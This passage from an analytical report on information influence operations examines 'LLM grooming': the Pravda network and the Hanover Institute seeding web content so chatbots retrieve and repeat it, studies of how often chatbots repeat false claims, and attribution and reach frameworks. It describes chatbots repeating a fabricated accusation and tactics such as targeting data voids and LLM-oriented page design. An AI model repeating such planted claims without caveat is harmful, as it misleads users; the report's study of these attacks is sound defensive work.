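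In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, concluded that the Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of websites, aimed to influence chatbots rather than people (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). NewsGuard said chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of answers. Trying to influence chatbots in this way became known as "LLM grooming", after large language models, and the term covers both routes.

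Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested the idea of LLM grooming in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. From Manchester and Bern, they put 13 questions to four chatbots. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported a false claim and 34 cited a Pravda site. Almost all the citations came in answers to very narrow questions, such as those about biological laboratories in Armenia. They concluded that the chatbots were short of good sources and that nobody had successfully groomed them. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

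Their results are good evidence that the Pravda network had not changed chatbots' answers generally. They are weaker evidence about what its owners intended, because an operator who wanted to influence chatbots would do best to write about things nobody else covers, and the citations would also cluster on narrow questions in that case.

### Why one study found 5 percent and another 70

The highest recent figures come from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*. The Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites for disinformation risk, commissioned the research and published it in October 2026. The study examined 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70 percent of its answers and Mistral in 71 percent.

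The "repeated" category includes both answers that present a claim as true and answers that report it with caveats. Asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defense and added that every report it had found came from Russian state media and that it could not find independent confirmation, much as a careful journalist might have. Mistral said in one answer that Russia had taken the village, naming the ministry as its source but giving no caveat. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28 percent and Mistral in 48 percent. Those are still large shares of all their answers, about a fifth for Claude and a third for Mistral.

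| Study | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues, tested April 2025 | 13, mostly very specific, on claims from the Pravda network | 5 percent of answers supported the claim |
| NPR, tested July 2026 | 30, on 15 false stories with a NewsGuard fact-check for each | Chatbots failed to debunk the story about a quarter of the time |
| GDI, published October 2026 | Chosen because mainstream coverage was missing or scarce | 70 and 71 percent repeated the claim; about 20 and 34 percent presented it as true |

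The choice of questions explains much of the difference. GDI built its questions from known data voids, so its figures show how the models behave where they are weakest and are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would meet a false claim. NPR's experiment with NewsGuard has the opposite bias, because somebody had already investigated every story. NewsGuard's own audit in January 2026 found that 11 AI tools repeated false claims in the news more than 28 percent of the time, close to NPR's result.

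But question selection can't explain everything, because most of the questions Alyukov and colleagues asked were narrow too. They tested older models on different claims, and each study used so few questions that a handful of unusual ones could change the result. GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times and got four kinds of answer, from a flat yes to a statement that there was no evidence. If GDI asked every question eight times, its 128 answers came from only 16 questions.

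GDI also tested whether excluding 191 sites from Claude's searches would help. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the block and for one with it. Blocking the sites made no clear difference to whether Claude agreed with the claims, although 34 answers are too few to settle that. Other sites may carry the same claims, so blocking known outlets does not necessarily keep the claims out of the search results.

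Retrieval can also weaken sanctions. The European ban on RT stopped search engines from sending it visitors, but Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports research showing that chatbots cite a banned source, in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. A reader who cannot easily open that source's site can still get its claims from a chatbot's answer.

### A false accusation in Texas

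On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting opened in Texas, an X account posted videos in which a man falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of sexually assaulting him as a pupil in 2012. Talarico had taught at the school the man named. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reported that the account used the name of a real former pupil, who said the next day that he was not the man in the videos and that Talarico had never harmed him. YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026) reported that Graphika attributed the videos with high confidence to Storm-1516, a Russian operation. Storm-1516 had spread a similar false accusation about Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, in 2024.

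The videos had more than 850,000 views within a day, and X suspended the account. The morning after they appeared, NewsGuard asked AI tools whether anyone had made such an accusation against Talarico. Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini repeated the fabricated story. AI Overview, the summary above Google's search results, also repeated it and cited pages that didn't mention it. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, describes the test in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

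The timing suggests retrieval, since developers do not normally retrain a model overnight. The case also fits a data void, because Lead Stories found no report of the accusation from an established outlet when it searched Google News and Yahoo News on October 21. The question was also hard to answer well. A fabricated man in a video had accused Talarico, so a bare "yes" would be literally defensible but badly misleading.

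In NPR's experiment three months earlier, AI Overview had debunked most of the false stories. Its failure here suggests that a tool can do well on known falsehoods and still repeat one that is a day old. Fact-checkers filled this void quickly, but a published correction does not always fix a model's answers. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about false claims both before and after it wrote about them.

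Brandt says it is unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots or benefited from them by accident. The operation had used the same approach in 2024, and a video that draws 850,000 views on X is worth making for its human audience alone. An analyst who recorded "targeted AI systems" would be guessing at intent, much like an analyst who chose "Cultivate Ignorant Agents" for the French lawyer in the howitzer case.

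### A think tank for machines to cite

The evidence of intent is stronger for the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. Its website looks like that of an American think tank and has published more than 100 reports on Israel and the Palestinians since August 2026, none with a named author. Politico first noticed the paperwork behind it. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) then traced the site to Piro, an American marketing firm working for the Israeli government's advertising agency through the French company Havas. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reviewed invoices totaling $1 million.

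Most of the headlines are questions that someone might type into a chatbot, such as "Why Is Israel Seen as the Aggressor?" The site also has an llms.txt file, which makes its pages easier for language models to read, but this alone is weak evidence because ordinary companies use such files too. Piro advertises a service called "AI Story Optimization" and says it writes content "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility". Its agreement with its client does not mention influencing AI, and its co-founder Daniel Rosenberg told Politico that the aim was to put accurate, sourced facts on the public record. Still, the site's design and Piro's advertising together are good evidence that it wrote for chatbots as well as people.

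The approach seems to have had some success. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1659* records tests in which ChatGPT and Perplexity cited Hanover's material in response to neutral questions, which is evidence that they retrieved it. Responsible Statecraft also relays a finding by Drop Site that Copilot and Gemini had been trained on a separate set of pro-Israel websites, but a researcher would first have to rule out that the chatbots had looked the sites up.

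Unlike most covert operations, Hanover names its sponsor. A notice at the foot of each page discloses the arrangement, and Piro files the reports with the US Justice Department. The filed copy of Hanover Institute's *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026), for example, carries the department's August 7 stamp. People who read a chatbot's summary instead of the page will learn who paid for it only if the chatbot includes the disclosure.

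### Labelling the Hanover Institute

DISARM's existing entries cover a fair amount of this, and they fit best where they describe the website itself.

| Evidence | Candidate label | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| A marketing firm runs a site that calls itself an institute | Think Tank Persona | Good, although the footer names the firm |
| The site uses question headlines and an llms.txt file | Use Search Engine Optimisation | Good for the method, but the label assumes a person choosing from a list of results |
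| Two AI-detection tools judged nearly all the sampled articles to be machine-written | AI-generated text | Fairly good, though such tools make mistakes |
| Unnamed researchers write the reports | Use Fake Experts | Poor, since nobody invented an expert and the authority comes from the institution |
| Piro advertises that it finds where a client's story is "thin, inconsistent, or missing" | Identify Data Voids | Uncertain, because this describes its service in general |

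The last label is also a problem because few subjects get more coverage than the war in Gaza. Hanover was competing with thousands of other sources, while the Talarico video had little or no competition. Hanover's tables, statistics and citations may have helped, as a NewsGuard analyst told Responsible Statecraft that language models favour those features.

"Laundering" is the most useful description, but it also fits the most awkwardly. When a chatbot summarises a Hanover report without mentioning Israel, the reader doesn't see the original source, as would happen with an intermediary in a laundering scheme. But Piro had disclosed that source, and the chatbot's developer had no part in the plan. An analyst can accurately say that the sponsor's identity was lost before the information reached the reader, but should specify where, because "laundering" on its own implies deliberate concealment.

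As with the Burke Institute, checking the reports for errors would not resolve this. In *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching*, Orr Bueno (2026) points out that a campaign like this can work by changing which claims look well sourced and which arguments are easy to retrieve. Some of Hanover's reports even contradict positions of the Israeli government.

Neither of the kill chain's engagement phases quite fits how Piro made contact with its audience. Piro chose its readers by guessing their questions, then waited for them to ask. An analyst could call this targeted engagement, but would have to stretch the definition, since Piro never approached anyone.

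The Diamond Model fits this case better because its original version separates the people an adversary targets from the systems it uses to reach them. An analyst could therefore record the American public as the target and the chatbot as the system used to reach it. DISARM could capture the same distinction with an additional code for an AI system as the intended recipient, provided analysts used it only when they had evidence like Piro's advertising.

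None of these labels would help a platform's investigators find the site. Investigators usually look for networks of fake accounts, and Hanover needed only a website. Even if Piro had run fake accounts to promote it, removing them would have left the pages available for chatbots to retrieve.

### Exposure without followers

Analysts usually estimate an operation's reach from followers, views and shares. The Talarico videos had 850,000 views, but nobody outside Google and Microsoft knows how many people asked chatbots about the accusation and received the false answer. Brandt argues that chatbots helped the claim reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. Without those numbers, this is speculation, and the videos' view count would be hard to exceed. The Breakout Scale, which rates how far content spreads beyond an operation's own accounts, has no obvious category for an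 answer that one person reads in private.

Exposure through a chatbot depends on how many people ask and how often the answer repeats the claim without a warning. Outsiders can estimate that frequency by asking the same question many times. A single screenshot isn't enough, because Mistral gave four kinds of answer about Volnoye. Links also don't reliably show which sources a chatbot used. In GDI's test, Claude sometimes searched the web without producing citations, so GDI had to identify the sources from the text of the answers.

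Only the AI companies know how many people ask chatbots these questions. Google objected to NPR's experiment partly on the grounds that such questions are "rare". That may well be true, but outsiders can't check. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregated data on chatbot use. Until they do, an analyst can record the exact question, the product, the date, the language and the share of repeated answers that presented the claim as true, and leave the size of the audience blank.

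## Can the frameworks show that a state is behind an operation?

Readers can find out which government paid for a Hanover Institute page by scrolling to the bottom. Most influence operations hide their sponsor, and a list of techniques does little to identify it because the list doesn't distinguish between who typed the posts, who employed that person, and who commissioned the work. In the port campaign, a freelancer types posts as a fisherman, the contractor pays her, and the government is the contractor's client. DISARM's codes for the false fishermen would be just as correct if the client were the rival port company.

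The evidence usually gets thinner as attribution becomes more precise. The phrase "a Russian operation" could refer to any of the four levels of precision described in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026). At the first level, an analyst can show only that the operators worked from a certain country. At the second, the analyst can tie them to an organisation, such as an army, without showing that they were following government policy. At the third, the analyst can tie an organisation to the government, for example through procurement contracts. At the fourth, the analyst can name the people involved and the authority they worked under.

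### From official channels to aligned ones

The FIMI Exposure Matrix, which EEAS introduced in its third threat report, sorts channels by how close they are to a state. Official and state-controlled channels are overt, while state-linked and state-aligned channels are covert. The shares below come from EEAS's March 2026 report and cover the roughly 3,000 channels that recurred most often in its incidents.

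| Level | Connection to the state | Share of channels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | A government body publishes in its own name | 2.5% | Press releases from the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service |
| State-controlled | A state openly controls the outlet | 7% | RT and the news agency TASS |
| State-linked | The channel has a tie to the state but does not disclose it | 4.5% | War on Fakes, a pro-Russian outlet |
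| State-aligned | Nobody has proved a tie, but the channel consistently supports the state's aims | 86% | Unattributed Telegram channels |

Most of the channels are therefore in the category with the weakest evidence. EUvsDisinfo, EEAS's project for exposing Russian disinformation, explains that analysts can attribute the other three categories to a state, whereas aligned channels show only a systematic match. The matrix lists aligned channels as covert, but some may have no state link to conceal. Someone who reposts RT every day because he agrees with it could count as an aligned channel. EEAS does have more evidence than agreement, since the same channels kept appearing in incidents alongside official Russian ones. That could mean central coordination, or just that they all follow the same Telegram feeds. The size of the category is also uncertain, because another passage in the March report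 gives it as 91 percent.

The incident figures need similar care. EEAS attributed 29 percent of its 540 incidents to Russia and 6 percent to China. It left the other 65 percent unattributed, while noting signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese channels. EEAS calls even Storm-1516, the operation behind the Talarico videos, "non-attributed" and "Russia-aligned".

EEAS can still track Storm-1516 because it treats the operation as an "information manipulation set", a collection of behaviours, tools and resources that presumably come from one actor, whoever that is. Without claiming to know who made two videos, an analyst can conclude that the same people probably made both. Technique labels help analysts group material this way, but the grouping does not answer any of the three questions.

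### What counts as evidence

The Information Influence Attribution Framework is a method for identifying who is behind an operation. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence and Hybrid CoE published the original version in 2022. It divides evidence into three kinds. Technical evidence includes traces such as domain registrations, server addresses and payments. In the port campaign, it might be a bank transfer from a ministry to the contractor. Behavioural evidence is how the operators work, such as forty fishermen posting within a minute of each other. Analysts mostly record it with DISARM. Contextual evidence covers the message, its timing and language, and who stands to gain. An example would be a burst of posts just before a vote on the port.

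Analysts also record whether each item came from open sources, a company's private data or classified intelligence. Deciding whether to name anyone requires a separate legal and ethical assessment, since a government with a strong case may keep quiet to protect a source. Smith and colleagues consider financial records the strongest evidence, but investigators who rely on open sources can rarely get them.

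Analysts using the framework are supposed to state their confidence, ideally for each claim separately, but the terms they use are not standard. A probability of 70 percent is "medium" confidence on one common scale and "high" on Microsoft's. Smith and colleagues reply that any scale will do if analysts define its grades, but a minister who reads "high confidence" in two reports may not check the definitions.

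To express how far a state was responsible, Smith and colleagues borrow a ten-step scale that Healey designed for cyberattacks. At one end, the state prohibits the activity and helps to stop it. At the other, its own staff carry it out. The middle steps are the hardest to tell apart:

- A state *encourages* an operation if officials endorse or repeat its claims as a matter of policy.
- It *shapes* one through informal contact, which an analyst might infer if the operation's story changes whenever the government's does.
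- It *coordinates* one by sharing information or giving technical help, often in secret.
- It *orders* one if it commands the third parties who do the work.

An analyst's confidence is separate from the state's degree of responsibility. An analyst could be almost certain that a government encouraged a campaign but only suspect that the government ordered it.

### How the framework did on Russian campaigns

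Smith and colleagues tested the framework on several Russian campaigns about Ukraine. They had a stake in the result, because Smith and Pamment had written the 2022 framework and Ukraine's Centre for Strategic Communications was a partner in the test.

Technical evidence worked best when investigators already knew the outlet. After the EU banned RT and Sputnik, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, looked for websites evading the ban. It required each candidate to match known sites on at least two technical indicators. Some used RT's own name servers, and some shared a Google Analytics account with a known RT site, which unrelated sites would have little reason to do.

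The evidence from fondfbr.ru was much weaker. This website spread a false story about Ukraine deporting children to Spain. It had a private registration and a free security certificate, and it shared a server with about 1,700 other sites. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that many harmless websites have the same features. The site's public association with Yevgeny Prigozhin, who founded the Internet Research Agency, is stronger evidence of a link to Russia than all of the technical details.

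Smith and colleagues used DISARM to describe a false story that Poland planned to annex western Ukraine. The story's makers had forged a video with the BBC's logo and billboards showing a Polish general. Eleven DISARM codes describe these methods well, but none is evidence of Russian involvement. Smith and colleagues call several of the Telegram channels "Kremlin-tied", and that description has to come from other evidence about who runs them.

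Only one case went through the whole framework. Analysts had collected more than 130,000 messages about corruption in Ukraine from the second half of 2023 and picked out 86 clusters they considered pro-Kremlin. Channels posing as Ukrainian media reposted the same items within one to three minutes. In one incident, 11 accounts left 19 nearly identical comments accusing President Zelenskyy and the United States of profiting from military aid. The comments matched templates from a Telegram channel called Digital Army of Russia. Smith and colleagues concluded with high confidence (at least 80 percent) that the Russian state's role was between "shaping" and "coordinating".

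The comment templates are good evidence that somebody organised the campaign. The strongest version of the conclusion, that a state coordinated it, has less support. The framework counts contracts, shared information or technical help as evidence of state coordination, but Smith and colleagues had no contracts or payment records. Part of their argument is also circular. They selected the clusters as pro-Kremlin partly because the stories matched Kremlin propaganda, then rated that match as strong contextual evidence.

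The investigators already considered every campaign in the test Russian, so the results can't show how often analysts using the framework would wrongly attribute a campaign to Russia. A better test would also include campaigns by political parties, companies and enthusiasts, and would not tell the analysts who ran each one.

Smith and colleagues do list what they were missing, and they sensibly conclude that a sound attribution needs independent indicators from at least two kinds of evidence. They add that "behavioural evidence alone rarely confirms attribution". To see why, suppose an analyst initially thinks a state and a private client are equally likely to be behind a campaign. The numbers here are invented. If 90 percent of state campaigns and 80 percent of private ones use fake local people, finding fake local people raises the probability that a state is responsible from 50 percent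 to only about 53 percent. Suppose also that investigators find a government contract in 5 percent of state campaigns and, because of forgery or error, in 0.1 percent of private ones. Finding a contract then raises the probability from 50 percent to about 98 percent.

A technique therefore helps with attribution only if other kinds of operators rarely use it. Even a distinctive habit, such as the port contractor's choice of profile pictures, points to the contractor, not the client, and the contractor may have a different client for the next job.

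### What identified the operators in six cases

The influence cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report give enough detail to separate the three questions. Four of them involve states.

| Operation | Who typed | Who employed them | Who commissioned the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio station in the Central African Republic | A Russian speaker in Bangui | Politology, an influence branch of the Wagner mercenary group | The Russian state, if the SVR controls Politology |
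| Russian state-media desks | Four people, including a former editor and a contractor | State outlets, in at least some cases | Probably the outlets themselves |
| Three Iranian institutions | Three account holders | The institutions, or they worked on the institutions' behalf | A ministry in one case; less clear in the others |
| UAE-linked operation | One person | Not stated | UAE officials, with high confidence |
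| Kenyan tweets | One person with a marketing business | Unknown | Unknown |
| Exiled Iranian opposition | Several people, at least four from the opposition's official media | The opposition's media | Probably its leadership, but unconfirmed |

The Central African investigation began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the mercenary group. The project's reporting also confirmed who was involved. It had reported that Wagner created and funded the station, Radio Lengo Songo, in 2017. Anthropic's logs also showed what the operator was making, including forged documents that purported to come from the Central African defence ministry and police. The operator also traded airtime for places on a training programme for foreign journalists run by Rossiya Segodnya, the state company behind Sputnik. The connection between Politology and the Russian government is the least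 documented part. Anthropic relies on an assessment that the SVR took control of Politology in late 2023, but does not say who made it.

Matching text was important evidence about the Russian state-media desks. A post on Sputnik Africa's X account and a Telegram post for Moldovan readers were both identical to text Claude had written. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the material ended up in state media. A match shows where the text went, but not whether an editor in Moscow had assigned it. That distinction hardly matters for captions on a state broadcaster, but it matters more for a supposedly independent Telegram channel that a contractor supplied with articles under a Sputnik presenter's supervision. Without evidence of that supervision, an analyst could only have called the channel state-aligned.

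The Iranian operators largely identified themselves. Claude is not available in Iran, so they used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide where they were, but they repeatedly told Claude their locations, institutions and jobs. Some of their documents had an institution's name in the footer, and public sources confirmed the roles of several people. One operator worked for the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which is under Iran's culture ministry, another for a propaganda office in Mashhad, and a third for the Bina Cultural Observatory. Anthropic calls all three "state-aligned". EEAS uses the same term for channels that nobody can tie to a state, so someone who reads both reports could badly underestimate the evidence against Iran.

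In the UAE case, too, much of the evidence of state involvement came from a document. The operator had given Claude a file of standing instructions for "a coordinated transatlantic and regional operation" against the Muslim Brotherhood, and the file named senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of the work. The operator also paid for a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. The instructions ruled out any mention of the UAE in either speech.

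Anthropic calls this operation "UAE-directed". The file shows who was supposed to receive the work, but it does not prove that they asked for it. A contractor hoping for a government client might write a similar file, much as GoLaxy's documents described what it wanted to sell. Anthropic may have better evidence that it has not published. Its report is also inconsistent about the testimony. The overview describes ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but the account of the case says Anthropic could not confirm that it reached its audience. An analyst should record that the operator wrote the speeches and treat their delivery as unconfirmed.

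No technique label identified the sponsor in any of these four cases, and in one the right label depends on who the sponsor was. The operator at Bina wrote messages in the voice of a spokesperson for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and Anthropic's overview lists impersonation of a state spokesperson among the tactics it found. But if the Guards commissioned the messages, the operator was doing a press officer's normal work, and the label "impersonated persona" would not apply.

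The attribution framework has no obvious category for what an operator admits to a chatbot. The nearest fit is probably private company data, although such admissions resemble what intelligence services learn from human sources. They are persuasive because the operators had little reason to deceive a chatbot. That may change now that AI developers publish what they find, since an operator could add a rival's letterhead to a document in the hope that somebody will notice and blame the rival. Public sources that confirm a person's job help guard against this, and they strengthen the Iranian attributions.

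Outsiders still have to take most of this on trust. Smith and colleagues criticize social media platforms for the same reason, because they name the people behind a network but seldom release the data. Anyone who repeats such an attribution also repeats any mistakes in it.

### The same behaviour without a state

Anthropic found no evidence that the government was involved in the Kenyan tweets and could not identify the organisation responsible. The tweets praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices and claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election. An analyst who asked who stood to gain would probably suspect the ruling coalition, and Anthropic considers that link plausible. It had found the account through a tip from OpenAI about a repeat offender.

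The operator used the same template, word for word, for the minister and for shops. In one shop advertisement, the operator turned a promotional message into a batch of tweets that seemed to come from ordinary customers, with a link in every fifth tweet. The label "coordinated posts by fake citizens" applies to both sets of posts. It would apply whether the minister's office paid for the tweets for the minister, a party donor paid, or the operator wrote them in the hope of being hired.

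The network linked to the exiled Iranian opposition is a harder case because it was so well organised. A committee approved its material, and editors passed drafts to managers. It collected posts from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, job, politics and arrest history. Smith and colleagues suggest that signs of substantial resources, such as paid staff, can support a finding of state coordination. This network had staff, satellite television and shortwave radio, but Anthropic did not attribute it to any state.

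Its methods also overlap with those of the UAE-linked operation. Both operations gave Claude standing instructions setting out a political doctrine, ran fake accounts and used the identities of real people or organisations. The main difference for attribution is in the names investigators found. The UAE operator's file listed officials, while at least four of the opposition's operators worked for its official media. References to "our contract" and the group's leadership suggest that somebody was giving orders, but Anthropic could not verify how much central control there was.

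### When a contractor does the work

Contractors can also make good technical evidence misleading. EEAS found one network of bot accounts on X that boosted both Operation Overload, which supports Russian interests, and Spamouflage, which supports Chinese ones. EEAS's explanation is that both operations hired the same supplier. The accounts seemed to be working through lists of posts to promote. EEAS has not published a contract, so this is also an inference from behaviour. An investigator using the Diamond Model might instead pivot from one operation to the other and conclude that Moscow and Beijing were working together, which would require much more coordination between the two governments.

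The Malaysian platform could also mislead an investigator. Anthropic traced it to a technology company in Istanbul, but the platform's fake news outlet republished articles from Russian and Chinese state media and removed the original names. The outlet might look like a front for either government if judged by content alone, though state media may just have been a convenient source of free articles.

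Paying a company gives the client what EEAS calls "plausible deniability". Investigators can sometimes identify the company but not the client, as happened with LKM and its 70 newsrooms. Occasionally they are more confident about the client than about who carried out the operation. For example, Anthropic described an operation that recruited informants to report on Uyghur fighters in Syria. It considered the operation aligned with the Chinese government, but had only low confidence that the operator was a contractor and not part of the state security service. That distinction would affect who could face sanctions, but the messages to the recruits would look the same either way.

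### Propaganda that needs no fake accounts

When a state publishes under its own name, attribution is easy and the frameworks have less to describe. In one of Anthropic's Russian cases, an employee of a state outlet turned material from news agencies, the SVR and the defence ministry into captions and voice-over scripts for broadcast, which required no false identity. An analyst could code a distorted fact in one of the scripts, but the outlet's influence comes mainly from owning a television channel.

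Radio Lengo Songo is a mixed case because it is a real station with real employees, but it deceived listeners by sounding local while a Russian directed it. The loyalty contracts and staff scoring kept its journalists compliant, so an analyst who recorded only the broadcasts would miss why they all had the same slant.

Sanctions target named people and organisations. The EEAS describes them as aimed at the actors and structures behind an operation, not at what it publishes. By March 2026 the EU had listed more than 200 such targets for FIMI, about 150 of them under its sanctions over Ukraine. For a ban on a broadcaster, proof of ownership is more useful than a long list of techniques.

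Diplomacy is the hardest case to fit into the frameworks. Ördén and Pamment (2021) point out in *What Is So Foreign About Foreign Influence Operations?* that governments routinely promote their culture and policies to people in other countries, and that other governments generally accept this as legitimate. It becomes illegitimate when it is deceptive, for instance when a government hides its identity or spreads lies. By that standard, a Russian cultural centre may openly argue that France has failed in Africa, but may not pass the argument off as a local journalist's opinion.

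EEAS does not always distinguish manipulation from state-controlled media. In its March report, it expects FIMI funding to rise as part of an increase in Russia's budget for state-controlled media, which is due to reach 146.3 billion roubles (about €1.56 billion) in 2026. That budget also pays for programmes that openly carry a state broadcaster's name. Some of these programmes are surely manipulative, but the budget total cannot show how many.

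### Are "foreign" and "inauthentic" neutral terms?

"Foreign" can be defended as an analytical term because it can describe a fact with practical consequences. If a government paid for a campaign, other governments can protest, expel diplomats or impose sanctions, none of which makes sense against a domestic party. There is also a democratic argument that a foreign state secretly interfering in an election is taking part in a decision that belongs to another country's citizens. Ördén and Pamment accept that the term is useful for protecting elections and in cases with overwhelming evidence of state-run hybrid warfare.

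They are much more sceptical about using it to judge political debate in general. They distinguish foreign states, foreign citizens and foreign interests, and find problems with each. Governments disagree about when propaganda by a foreign state breaks international law. France holds that distorting an election can violate a country's sovereignty, while Britain looks for coercion. Excluding foreign citizens would conflict with human rights law, which protects everyone's freedom of expression. It would also let a wealthy person with few ties to Malta buy citizenship there and speak freely about EU politics, while a foreigner who had lived in the country for decades could not. "Foreign interests" is broader still, and could include the views of a voter who sincerely agrees with another government.

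Whether the exiled Iranian opposition counts as foreign or domestic depends on the definition. It operates abroad and addresses people inside Iran, but it aims to change who governs Iran. Technical evidence cannot settle whether to classify it as foreign because of its location or domestic because of its purpose.

"Foreign" is also a poor starting point for an investigation. Smith and colleagues note that foreignness often prompts investigators to look more closely at a piece of content, but establishing it requires attribution. Investigators therefore have to begin with a suspicion, and what they suspect depends on their institution's priorities. EEAS explains in *The threat landscape* that its monitoring reflects its external mandate and concentrates on Russia and China. A critical blog post, *The Shadow FIMI OSINT Report*, accuses the EU of refusing to name American and Israeli networks.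 The post is a polemic and weak evidence about those networks, but its complaint about selection is harder to dismiss, because an institution that looks mainly for Russian and Chinese operations will mainly find them. EEAS acknowledges that its data are not representative, so they can't support a ranking of countries by how much they interfere.

Ördén and Pamment would rather judge techniques than nationalities, for example by restricting artificial ways of making a post look popular. Being able to judge the technique is the main argument for using "inauthentic" as a criterion. For fake accounts, a rule against false identities is fairer than a rule based on where the operator comes from, and it is easier to enforce because an analyst does not have to know who is paying.

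But people hide their identities for many reasons, and somebody has to decide which are acceptable. An Iranian dissident who posts under a false name is protecting herself from arrest. The opposition's operators also used a false identity when they had an AI agent pose as a real activist to his own contacts. Most people would condemn only the second, because the contacts had trusted a particular man. Both cases involve a false identity, so telling them apart requires a judgement about harm and consent.

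The criterion of inauthenticity is weakest when the people involved are real. The two speakers at the Human Rights Council were to appear under their own names, and politicians and campaigners often read out speeches written by someone else. The testimony was deceptive because it was meant to sound like independent evidence about Sudan while serving a government with a stake in the war there. An analyst would have to show who was behind the testimony before calling it inauthentic.

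## How do analysts rate an operation's reach, and does reach mean effect?

The forty false fishermen would get the same DISARM codes whether ten people or ten million read their posts. An analyst deciding which of two campaigns to tackle first therefore needs a separate measure of how far each has spread. Analysts usually choose the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo (2020) designed for people investigating live operations. OpenAI and Anthropic both use it to rate the influence operations they disclose.

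### Six categories

In the scale's terms, the insertion point is where operators first place their material, such as a Facebook group. A breakout moment occurs when people outside the operation pick up the material and carry it to a new community. Nimmo prefers "insertion point" to "target audience" because an analyst can see where a post appeared but can't reliably tell whom the operators meant to reach.

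| Category | What puts an operation at this level | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
| One | The material stays on one platform, in the community where operators placed it | A Polish network produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes in 2017 and had stopped within a couple of hours |
| Two | It reaches new communities on one platform, or operators post it on several platforms and it spreads on none | Spamouflage posted on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but only its own accounts reacted |
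| Three | Outsiders spread it to new communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory, before the press reported it |
| Four | Mainstream media report it | Reuters briefly reported a false story about Qatar's World Cup from a fake website that Iranian operators had made |
| Five | A politician, celebrity or other prominent outsider repeats it | The musician Roger Waters repeated a false claim that the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue group, were fake |
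| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence | The chair of the US Democratic National Committee resigned in 2016 after Russian military intelligence leaked stolen emails |

An operation belongs in Category Three rather than Category Two only if other people spread its material. Being on several platforms is not enough, because operators can do that just by opening more accounts.

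A rating describes one moment, so an operation's rating can fall as well as rise. The Internet Research Agency reached Category Six in 2016, but by October 2019 it was working mainly on Instagram with limited spread. Operations seldom stay in Category Three for long, because a story spreading on several platforms tends to attract reporters.

Category Six partly measures urgency. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged people to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen protesters and about 60 counter-protesters came, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo still rates the operation Six, because an investigator who had found the invitations beforehand would have needed to act quickly. Analysts can lower such a rating afterwards, but until they do, an operation rated Six may have reached far fewer people than one rated Four.

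The scale measures spread, although the paper's subtitle refers to "measuring the impact of influence operations" and Nimmo used "impact" again in the title of a chapter in a Carnegie Endowment (2022) collection. Nimmo argues that outsiders can't practically measure changes in opinion while an operation is under way. They can check whether its material has reached a new community, which it must do before it can change minds there. A high rating therefore indicates potential impact. For example, a legislator may repeat a false claim in a debate, but everyone else may reject it.

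Inconsistent terms make reach and effect easier to confuse. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* compares several frameworks and finds that they use different names for impact, including "effect" and "effectiveness".

### Why OpenAI downgraded Stop News

Stop News was a Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing company, that posed as news outlets for readers in Africa and Britain. OpenAI rated it Category Three in October 2024, largely because it seemed to have "information partnerships" with British websites. If a site's owners choose to carry an operation's articles, people outside the operation are spreading its material.

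VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators seem to have exploited technical flaws to add articles without the site administrators' knowledge. OpenAI lowered its rating to Two in *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), published that October.

The articles were still on the same websites, and only the explanation of how they got there had changed. An analyst using the Breakout Scale therefore has to settle attribution, meaning who belongs to the operation. Someone comparing the 2024 and 2025 ratings might also conclude that Stop News's reach had shrunk, when OpenAI was correcting a mistake.

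The audience figures support the lower rating. By August 2025 the operation's main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts seemed to have more than four retweets. An AI-generated newsreader appeared on a TikTok channel and a YouTube channel with about 1,900 followers each. The 56 TikTok videos averaged 105 likes, and their views ranged from 87 to 63,300. The 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total, an average of about 5,100 each. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had re-shared the videos or that news media had cited them.

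The video with 63,300 views shows a gap in the scale. A breakout requires somebody to pass the material on, but TikTok recommends videos to strangers whether or not anyone shares them, so a video can reach a fairly large audience without a breakout. View counts are also unreliable because operators can buy artificial views. The best record would therefore give both the category and the counts.

### Anthropic's ratings against the definitions

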